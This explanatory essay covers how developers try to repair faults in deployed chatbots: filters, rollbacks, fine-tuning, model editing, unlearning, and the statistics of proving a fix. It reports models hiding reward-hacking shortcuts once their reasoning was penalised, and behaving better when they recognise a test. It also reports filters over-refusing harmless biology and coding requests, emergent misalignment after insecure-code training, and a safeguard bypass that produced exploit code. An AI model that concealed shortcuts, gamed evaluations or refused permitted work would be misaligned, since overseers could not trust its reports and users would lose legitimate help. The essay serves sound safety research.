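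Invented facts are a clearer example. OpenAI also tested seven models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without web search. GPT-4o gave false answers 52 percent of the time, and the GPT-5 model that replaced it did so 47 percent of the time. The rate was 40 percent for the most capable GPT-5 model and 46 percent for its predecessor. A small model had the lowest rate, 26 percent, but it answered only 22 percent of the questions correctly and apparently declined to answer about half. If a regulator had ordered OpenAI to go back to a version that did not make things up, there would have been no such version, and reverting from GPT-5 to GPT-4o would have made the problem slightly worse.

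### Switching off a model or a feature

Anthropic faced a similar situation in June 2026 with a new model, Claude Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several older, less capable models, including some from competitors, could find the same weaknesses, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic took this as evidence that the behaviour was not especially dangerous. It also meant that rolling back to an earlier model would not have removed the behaviour.

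The US government learned of Amazon's findings and on 12 June, three days after the model's release, barred foreign nationals from using it, effective immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone, and most users did not regain access until 1 July. A shutdown like this prevents the public from accessing the fault without requiring developers to diagnose it, but it also cut off people who were using the model for harmless work.

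A provider can often switch off one part of a service rather than the whole model. When xAI froze Grok's account on X in July 2025, the public posts stopped, but people could still talk to the chatbot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The freeze did not change what the chatbot would say in private.

Limiting a tool can be more precise. ChatGPT can read private material such as a user's email, and OpenAI wanted to prevent malicious web pages from tricking the model into sending it elsewhere. According to the *GPT-5 System Card*, once the model has connected to such material, it can browse only stored copies of web pages. Ordinary code enforces the limit, so it holds even if the model requests a live page. However, the stored copies may be out of date.

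### What filters miss and what they wrongly block

To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new filter and left the main model unchanged. Its filters are smaller AI models. When one flags a request to Fable 5, the product sends that request to a weaker Claude model instead. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and that some of the flagged requests were harmless.

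The new filter took about two weeks. In more than 99 percent of cases, it blocks the technique that Amazon reported, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic did not say how many more. The two results are connected because many requests about software security could come from either an attacker or a defender. If the developer makes the filter stricter to catch more attackers, it will usually block more defenders too, unless it also becomes better at telling them apart.

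Anthropic, by contrast, loosened its biology filter. When Fable 5 was released, the filter blocked almost all biology questions, including those about symptoms and laboratory results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules, producing new training examples from them and retraining the filter. Biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85 percent less often, though questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go there. The company says it checked that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on dangerous requests, but it did not give the rate at which the filter misses them.

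For earlier filters, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives figures for both kinds of error:

| System | Harm missed | Harmless requests refused | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without these filters | 86% of attacks succeeded | Not given | None |
| First version of the filters | 4.4% of attacks succeeded | 0.38 percentage points more than without them | 23.7% |
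| Newer version | One serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts | 0.05% | About 1% |

The newer version uses less computing because a simple check screens every exchange, using calculations the model has already made. Only suspicious exchanges go to a stronger filter, which examines the question and answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper describing this version, reports that the system uses one-fortieth as much computing as the team's baseline filter.

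The figures for missed harm are not directly comparable. The 4.4 percent is the share of attacks that worked, while the newer figure counts the serious weaknesses that testers found in more than 1,700 hours, and one weakness may let many requests through. The refusal rate of 0.05 percent comes from a month of real use of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even at that low rate, a service handling a hundred million harmless requests a day would refuse 50,000 of them.

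Refusals can be far more common in a specialised field. *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening genetic designs, tested several models on 100 sequences standing in for toxins and 100 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18 respectively, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. These counts don't separate refusals by a filter from refusals by the model, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's own figures. Because the task was a safety check, refusing to assess a dangerous sequence was also not necessarily the right result.

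The abilities a filter guards stay in the model's weights, however accurate the filter is. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to selected organisations for defending their software, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic can therefore decide who gets which abilities without training two models, and can adjust the filters whenever it likes. As The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* pointed out, this also makes the product a "moving target" for outside testers, whose results may no longer apply after the next adjustment.

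## What happens when developers change the model's weights?

Developers can change the model itself, and not just the filters and instructions around it, by fine-tuning it, editing selected weights, applying one of several unlearning methods, or training a new model from scratch. Training a new model costs far more than the alternatives. The cheaper methods often hide a fault without removing it, and all of them can change behaviour the developers meant to leave alone.

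### How far fine-tuning spreads

Because fine-tuning adjusts the same weights as pre-training, its effects can spread well beyond the subject of the new examples.

For *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The new model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers 20 percent of the time to selected questions unrelated to programming. For example, it praised Nazi ideology and asserted that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, while the more recent GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time after the same kind of training. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that departs from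 what a model's developers intended.

When the training examples showed a user asking for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, the model's answers to other questions stayed normal, so the flawed code alone did not explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intent behind the training answers matters more than their content. The effect also appears in newer and larger models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four model families tested, including a Qwen model with 397 billion weights.

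Ordinary errors in the data used to repair a chatbot could have an effect similar to training it on deliberately sabotaged code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model then suggested robbing a bank. When the team mixed right and wrong examples, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice, or three quarters of the code, was wrong.

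Checking the training data helps, but reading it won't reveal every cause of misalignment. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers, removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a new model on the rest. This training could still make the new model misaligned.

The misalignment was surprisingly easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5 percent. Some other kinds of bad behaviour did not fully return to their original levels even after longer training, and the team warned that light fine-tuning may not fix other faults.

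A later study gives another reason for caution. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) put models through the same insecure-code training, then fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The repaired GPT-4o seemed aligned on the usual questions. But when a system prompt told it to write its answers as Python strings, a format that resembles the original code examples, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the instruction. This rate is low, but the original model gave no misaligned answers.

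The contrast was much greater when a single round of training mixed good and bad examples. With 20 percent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on the usual questions but 22.3 percent of the time with the Python instruction, so a developer who tested only the usual questions would have released this model as sound.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that explains the bad behaviour, so that the model does not adopt it in general. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt describing the model as a malicious assistant. When tested without a prompt, it behaved better than a model trained without the inoculation, but even prompts asking for honesty could bring the misalignment back. Misalignment was especially frequent with a prompt telling the model that it was not afraid to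 offend the politically correct and should reflect the tone of the post, which is very close to the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies. The same prompt did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1. A prompt that is harmless with one set of weights can therefore cause bad behaviour after developers update the model.

### Finding and adjusting internal features

Programmers would rather find the cause of a fault than suppress it with more training, and the OpenAI team came fairly close to finding the cause. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Wang and colleagues trained a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, to break each list into a small number of components chosen from a dictionary of 2.1 million. Each component, or feature, is a direction in the space of activations, and people can often recognise what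 it stands for from the texts that activate it most.

The team compared the features' activity before and after the harmful fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 that had risen most. They then changed the model's activations while it was running:

new activations = old activations + strength × feature direction

A feature was probably part of the cause if adding it made the healthy model misbehave and subtracting it made the misaligned model behave better. Of the ten features with the strongest effects, the most powerful was most active in quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona". Several others were related to sarcasm. The researchers think the model had already learned to imitate such characters from its pre-training text, and that the bad examples made it more likely to do so in general.

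This is the best evidence so far that engineers can trace a broad fault in a language model to something specific inside it. The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, before the team's tests detected any misalignment, so it could serve as an early warning. But subtracting a feature is a less complete repair than patching a line of code, because it changes the activations each time the model runs and leaves the weights as they were. Too strong an adjustment also makes the answers incoherent, so the researchers chose strengths that kept incoherent answers to 10 percent or less.

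They also had an unusually easy case, because they already knew what the bad behaviour was, could provoke it reliably, and could compare the model with a healthy version from just before a short round of training. A developer who receives complaints about a finished product may have none of these advantages.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) extended the comparison to several models. In all of them, harmful training strengthened features connected with sarcasm, manipulation, role play and attempts to get around a model's restrictions. It weakened features connected with refusals, empathy and responses to people in crisis. But most of the features with the largest changes had no apparent connection with misalignment, and many detected particular tokens or the structure of a conversation. The researchers had to sort through them by hand and chose about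 30 per model for further tests. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) proposes blocking selected features of this kind during fine-tuning to prevent the misalignment from developing.

### Editing a single fact

Model editing is closer to the popular idea of correcting a database entry. The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) presented in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

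They first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the beginning of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the numbers representing "Space Needle", so that it would probably no longer answer "Seattle". Finally, they restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Across 1,000 facts, restoring activations in the middle layers had a strong effect at the last token of the subject's name.

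ROME treats a table of weights in one of these layers, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is a list of numbers that represents the subject, and multiplying W by k gives the value, a list that represents what the model recalls about that subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs the subject's key, k\*, and a new value, v\*, which a computer finds by searching for numbers that lead the model to answer "Paris". It then calculates a new table:

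Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the wanted value and the current one. C records how strongly the keys in ordinary text, here a sample of Wikipedia, use each input to the layer. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, directs most of the change to inputs that other subjects rarely use. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and multiplying a column by a row gives the simplest kind of table, called rank one.

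For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and a large first output leads to the answer "Seattle" while a large second output leads to "Paris". Semicolons separate the rows of each table.

- The layer starts as W = [1 1; 0 0], and the Space Needle's key is k\* = (1, 1). The present value is Wk\* = (2, 0), which means Seattle.
- The wanted value is v\* = (0, 2), so the gap is (−2, 2).
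- Other subjects use the second input more than the first, so C = [1 0; 0 4]. Then C⁻¹k\* = (1, 0.25), and the divisor is 1 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25.
- Λ = (−2, 2) / 1.25 = (−1.6, 1.6), and the added table is [−1.6 −0.4; 1.6 0.4].
- The new layer is Ŵ = [−0.6 0.6; 1.6 0.4]. For the Space Needle it now gives (0, 2), which means Paris.

Another Seattle landmark with the key (0, 1) had the value (1, 0) before the edit and has (0.6, 0.4) after it. The answer is still Seattle, but by a smaller margin. Without C, the edit would have changed this landmark's answer to Paris too. The answer for a rarer subject with the key (1, 0) does change to Paris, because the formula put most of the change into the first input, the only one this subject uses. Real layers have thousands of inputs, so keys overlap less, but an edit can still change the answers for other subjects.

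ROME changes a fact by editing one table of weights, without retraining the model, and it did well in its first tests. Meng and colleagues inserted thousands of false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The new answer became more probable than the old one in nearly every case, and this held for 96.4 percent of rephrased questions. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the correct answer was more probable than the false one 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before editing.

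The paper also describes how a ROME edit differs from a corrected database entry. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same statement with Seattle first, so changing both takes two edits. An edit that made the physicist Pierre Curie a specialist in medicine changed that fact as intended, but the model also made up related claims, writing that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

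### Related facts, realistic tests and repeated edits

If the footballer Lionel Messi changes teams, his league and country of residence may change as well. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edited models handle such consequences. It counted only edits that had worked, and only related questions for which the model had known the original answer. Even so, average accuracy with ROME and two similar methods was between 38 and 66 percent. In at least 68 percent of the failures it examined, the model gave a new wrong answer or avoided answering, rather than repeating its old answer. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) still found a significant gap between performance on edited facts and on related knowledge.

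Cohen and colleagues got better results without changing any weights. When they put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that", average accuracy was 29 points higher than with ROME on one model and more than 10 points higher on another. If a company's chatbot gives an outdated fact, correcting a retrieved document may therefore work better than editing the model, as well as being easier.

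Many reports of successful editing also relied on lenient tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct a model's wrong answers to questions. The average success rate was 38.5 percent in realistic conditions, compared with about 96 percent in earlier studies.

Earlier testers typically asked the question in the exact words used for the edit. As the model answered, they gave it the correct preceding tokens, so that one mistake could not lead to another. They also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. When an edited model was left to finish on its own, it often gave the right answer and then repeated it endlessly or added something false.

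The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. MEMIT is a version of ROME that can edit many facts at once, while GRACE and WISE store new facts in modules added to the model. The last column uses a smaller set of questions.

| Method | Usual test, one edit | Realistic test, one edit | Realistic test, after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% |
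| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% |

After 1,000 edits with ROME or MEMIT, the model also scored zero on unrelated questions. Later edits had overwritten earlier ones and damaged the rest of the model. A company that hoped to correct errors this way as users reported them would soon have thousands of edits to make.

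Researchers have since made considerable progress on this problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, found that a model's general abilities depend heavily on a few dominant directions in its tables of weights, and that repeated edits gradually disrupt these directions. Their method protects them, and it largely preserved general abilities in tests of up to 20,000 edits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that older methods reduced scores on general language tasks to nearly zero within about 4,000 edits, while its own method avoided a collapse through 20,877 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) and *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) also describe methods that keep general abilities largely intact over long series of edits.

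*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), published in November, reports that some recent editing methods can still deteriorate after a few thousand edits, while methods that give the same result as making all the edits at once preserved general language ability after 10,000. Standard tests may also miss some of the damage. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) found that only about 33 percent of the answers in a widely used test for side effects matched those Llama 3 gave before any editing. A model may still judge grammar and recognise the mood of a film review after 10,000 edits without being able to infer what those edits imply.

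Editing poses a further problem in models that write out their reasoning before answering. *CRANE* (2026), a study of such models that also process images, found that edits deep enough to carry over to new questions tended to destroy the format of the reasoning. Shallower edits left the format intact but did not carry over. In some cases, the written reasoning included arguments against the new fact on the grounds that it contradicted other knowledge.

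### What unlearning removes

People sometimes complain that a model contains information it should not, such as a person's private details or how to make a toxic molecule. Unlearning is supposed to address this, but the word covers several aims. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing the influence of training data from suppressing what a model produces. It also points out that much of the information in a model is latent, meaning that it comes from patterns across many documents.

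Removing data has a fairly clear meaning. A web page was either in the training set or not, and the aim is a model like one trained without that page. Knowledge of how to make a toxic molecule is harder to remove because a model can piece it together from ordinary chemistry, and nobody can list every document that contributed. Suppressing outputs means making certain answers less likely through further training, editing or a filter, even if the weights still contain the knowledge behind them.

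Achieving one of these aims does not guarantee achieving another. A model can produce a phone number even if its developers removed every record of it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because those pictures included photographs that people had taken of the character and shared. With suppression, the model stops producing the material but may still contain it.

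Most unlearning methods for chatbots suppress information, and researchers can show this by training the model a little more. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they had supposedly lost, then tested them on others. Accuracy returned nearly to its original level, and the paper concludes that most of the information "was hidden, not removed from the weights".

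Even harmless training can undo unlearning. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), researchers tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from models and then trained them on ordinary web text. In most cases, 100 training steps restored performance completely. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also describes forgotten content returning after training on separate, harmless data. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), by contrast, a few samples related to the forgotten material brought it back in full, but unrelated samples did not. The risk evidently depends on the unlearning method and the new data. A developer who later updates the model for another reason may accidentally bring back what was removed.

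Unlearning a habit was no more durable in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026). A model that had unlearned a deceptive behaviour showed it in 2 to 3 percent of tests after retraining on ten examples of it, but in 88 percent after retraining on 25.

Some models seem to resist relearning, but *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) links this resistance to a broader loss of ability. The researchers retrained 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B after attempts to make them forget hazardous biology and computer security. Versions that had forgotten the material but were otherwise largely unchanged regained much of it, with accuracy rising by 27 and 30 percentage points for two variants of a common method. The heavily changed versions that regained little had already lost much of their general ability. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026)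 presents an addition to existing methods that consistently reduces how much of the forgotten material returns.

In practice, whether unlearning lasts depends largely on who controls the weights. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), 200 training steps after unlearning restored nearly all of a model's performance on hazardous biology, and none of the methods tested withstood such an attack. But the unlearning added a calculated set of numbers to the weights, and a provider that controls the model can add them again, with little computation, after each round of fine-tuning. The developer of an open-weight model can do this for its own copy but not for copies that other people have downloaded and retrained.

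### Retraining without the bad data

The only sure way to remove a document's influence from an ordinary language model is to delete it from the training data and train a new model. Researchers often call this the "gold standard" of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues put the phrase in quotation marks because retraining directly removes only the material that developers can find in the training data. The new model may still learn the same thing from other documents and produce similar material. Retraining a very large model is also often too expensive.

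OpenAI repaired the misaligned GPT-4o with about 120 examples, or 60,000 tokens if each example had 500. Pre-training the same model on a dataset the size of FineWeb would take 15 trillion tokens, which is 250 million times as many and would require roughly 250 million times as much computing. OpenAI would then have to repeat the fine-tuning and safety training. It could save money by handling many requests in one training run, but the people who made them would have to wait.

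Cheaper methods can give the same guarantee, such as training separate parts of a system on separate portions of the data so that only one part needs retraining. Developers have to plan for this before the original training, and Bogen and colleagues note that nobody can apply such methods afterwards to a model like Llama 3 405B. Most were designed for simpler models, and they remain very expensive for large ones.

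Retraining also has side effects. Training is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples, so two models trained on identical data can answer the same question differently. The new model may lack the old fault but have others, so its developer will have to test it again from the beginning.

Developers can avoid some of this by filtering the data before they train the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering pre-training data gives open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering. This fits the relearning experiments. A little further training can bring back knowledge that is merely hidden, but someone has to teach a model material it never learned.

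Filtering requires developers to decide in advance what to leave out, and the boundary is often unclear. A narrow filter may miss documents that let the model work out the same information, while a broad one removes legitimate biology or chemistry along with the dangerous material. Users can also supply the missing knowledge in a prompt, and a capable model may be able to use it. Filtering also doesn't help a model that has already been trained when people discover the fault, as OpenAI found with its goblins.

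## How can anyone tell whether a fix worked?

Stenberg needed only one test to show that his patch for curl worked, but a developer who has changed a chatbot's prompt, filters or weights has no such test. Suppose a chatbot has recommended dangerous doses of a medicine, and its developer tells a regulator that the problem is fixed. The regulator needs to know whether the dangerous advice has become rarer, whether it returns when people word the question differently, and whether the change broke anything else. The developer can answer only from samples of the model's behaviour, and a model that never fails in a large sample may still fail many times in use.

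### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the developer asks the repaired model 10,000 questions about doses and every answer is safe. If the model fails at a rate p, each answer is safe with probability 1 − p, and n independent answers are all safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on p is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

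n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

and because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small,

p ≈ 3 / n

When a model passes every test, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 3 failures in 10,000, or 30,000 dangerous answers across 100 million comparable conversations. There may be far fewer, or none, but the test can't show that. To bring the limit down to 30 dangerous answers, the developer would need 10 million clean tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of questions, while models in use process billions a day.

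*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how often a faulty model would pass by luck. The table gives the chance that a test finds no failures.

| True failure rate | 250 questions | 520 questions | 2,100 questions | 10,000 questions | 100,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
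| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 questions, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100. Kaur argues that such tests still have value. Passing one is good evidence that a model doesn't have a fault that appears once in a hundred answers, but almost no evidence that it doesn't have one that appears once in 10,000.

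These figures assume independent tests. In practice, testers often write a few dozen questions and produce many variations of each, and a model that handles one variation will tend to handle the others. A standard correction divides the number of questions by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of variations in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variations and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 10,000 questions are worth about 2,900, and the limit rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 10 in 10,000. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but the direction of the correction is certain.

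Asking each question once can also mislead, because a model may answer it safely nine times and dangerously the tenth. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures when the same prompt is repeated, including a failure rate of about 5.5 percent at the decoding setting meant to remove randomness.

### Has the fault become rarer?

A developer has to test both the old model and the repaired one, because the old model might have passed the same test. If the fault used to appear once in 10,000 answers, the old model would have passed a test the size of AdvBench, which has 520 questions, about 95 percent of the time. Small improvements are also hard to detect. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 questions for each version to have an 80 percent chance of noticing that a failure rate has halved from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.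 With 520 questions, the chance is less than one in four.

Developers can do much better if they already know how to provoke the fault. In an invented example from Kaur, a search by skilled testers provokes the fault in 90 percent of faulty models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the search finds nothing, the odds that the model is still faulty fall to a ninth of their previous value, since 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9. Getting the same evidence from random questions would take about 4,400 of them if a faulty model went wrong once in 1,000 questions and an acceptable one once in 2,000. The search must also succeed much less often against acceptable models than against faulty ones. If it succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable models, finding nothing would reduce the odds by only a third.

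To measure how well a test finds a fault, testers need a model that they know has the fault. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests expose them. After a repair, the obvious model to use is the version from before the repair. If a test cannot find the fault in that version, finding nothing in the new version is no evidence that the fault is gone.

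A hundred attempts by a tester, each based on the result of the last, make up one search. Kaur warns that counting them as a hundred independent tests would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

### Different wording, real use and deliberate attacks

A repaired model may pass the questions that exposed a fault but still fail when they are asked differently. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, a repaired GPT-4o passed the usual questions but still misbehaved when told to answer in the form of Python strings. Kaur lists other changes that have defeated safety training, such as putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role play. Testers can therefore rewrite each question in several ways and keep some kinds of rewording secret from the developer, who might otherwise train the model on them.

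Even a very large test can miss a fault if its questions differ from those people ask. If the developer tests only in English and the dangerous doses now appear only in Portuguese, a million clean results do not rule out a high failure rate for Portuguese speakers. Kaur compared 9,089 questions from real chatbot users with two public test sets, one of them AdvBench. On a measure of shared wording, the test questions scored 0.18 for similarity to each other and 0.057 for similarity to the users' questions. The tests therefore do not represent ordinary use, but they may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

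The rule of three describes failures that people come across by chance, not failures that attackers look for. If a prompt gets a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, somebody who sends it 3,000 times has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one. Attackers also learn from each refusal and share what works. Once they find a prompt that works, the earlier average failure rate has little meaning.

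Jones and colleagues partly overcame the small size of tests by estimating the probability that each question produces the bad behaviour, even if it never does so in the test. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and look at the ten riskiest questions. Among such questions, the logarithm of the share that exceeds a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They extend this line to estimate how risky the worst question in a much larger set will be. When they used 900 questions to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

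A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether to release a model, but too coarse for certifying a repair. The forecasts also depend heavily on which questions are in the test, and they assume that later questions come from the same source. The attackers in these experiments did not adapt to the model's answers.

### Did anything else break?

Programmers guard against regressions by rerunning old tests after every change, which they call regression testing. Developers of AI models can do this too, but they have to decide which of a model's many abilities to check. Anthropic's first tests missed the harm done by its prompt edit, and OpenAI's missed the flattery.

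XSTest, one of the test sets Kaur examined, uses 250 safe prompts to check whether a model refuses harmless requests, a common side effect of stricter safeguards. If a repaired model answers all 250, its refusal rate on similar requests could still be as high as 1.2 percent, the 95 percent upper confidence bound given by the rule of three. A model that wrongly refused one request in 1,000 would usually get a perfect score.

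Running more tests creates more false alarms. If a developer checks 20 unrelated abilities and each check has a 5 percent chance of wrongly showing a decline, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. But a developer who dismisses unwelcome results as chance can overlook real damage. Kaur recommends that developers publish in advance what they will measure, how small a change they need to detect and what result would stop a release.

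### When only the measurement improves

Developers look for signs of trouble in the reasoning that many models write out before answering. One common fault is reward hacking, or taking a shortcut to score well without doing the task properly. For instance, a model might write a program that works only on the inputs used to test it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The terms the model used when openly discussing shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, so anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have reported a great improvement. But the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Features of its solutions that are associated with shortcuts also became 26 percent more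 common, according to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

If that last figure applies to the shortcuts themselves, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end of training for every 100 it took at the start. It would have mentioned 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, while the number it left out would have risen from 11 to 46. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so these numbers may not hold elsewhere. Google also examined a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

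The same thing can happen whenever a developer trains a model against the measure it later uses to judge the repair. OpenAI's trial of its flattering update had a similar weakness. Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It is also a reason to judge a repair by something the training could not directly affect, which here would mean checking the finished solutions for shortcuts.

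### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better in tests than in use because it can tell them apart. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence published by developers. Anthropic's researchers found internal signs that a model had recognised a test in about 26 percent of problems from a programming benchmark, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations. OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research found that a model misbehaved covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about whether it was being tested, and less often when they inserted such reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues treat the test setting as one more input that affects the output, and do not claim that models are aware in any deeper sense.

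Other researchers have found smaller effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of open-weight models in which adding or removing such thoughts changed the answers little, if at all. The size of the problem therefore seems to depend on the model and the behaviour, so a regulator can't apply a standard correction.

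How often a model mentions being tested is a poor measure of how often it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after a task whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 percent of the time and the later Opus 4.6 identified them 45.5 percent of the time, but unprompted mentions fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer when it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. None of the methods they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's internal activations.

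Vishwarupe and colleagues use an invented example to show how a model that recognises tests could appear to meet a safety limit it exceeds in use. The model misbehaves in 5 percent of tests, and the limit is 10 percent. If recognising the tests suppresses the behaviour by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25 percent. A larger test of the same kind would only estimate the wrong rate more precisely. Testers would do better to present the same tasks in a form that closely resembles real use and compare the results.

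### "Fixed" as a rate below a stated limit

A regulator could treat an AI model as fixed once its developer provides statistical evidence that the failure rate is below a stated limit. Other industries already rely on this kind of evidence for products that people trust with their lives. Aviation regulators require evidence that catastrophic failures of an airliner are extremely improbable, not that they are impossible. In medicine, a trial in which none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure is still consistent with a risk of one in 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how regulators use this calculation, known as the rule of three, for side effects that did not occur in trials.

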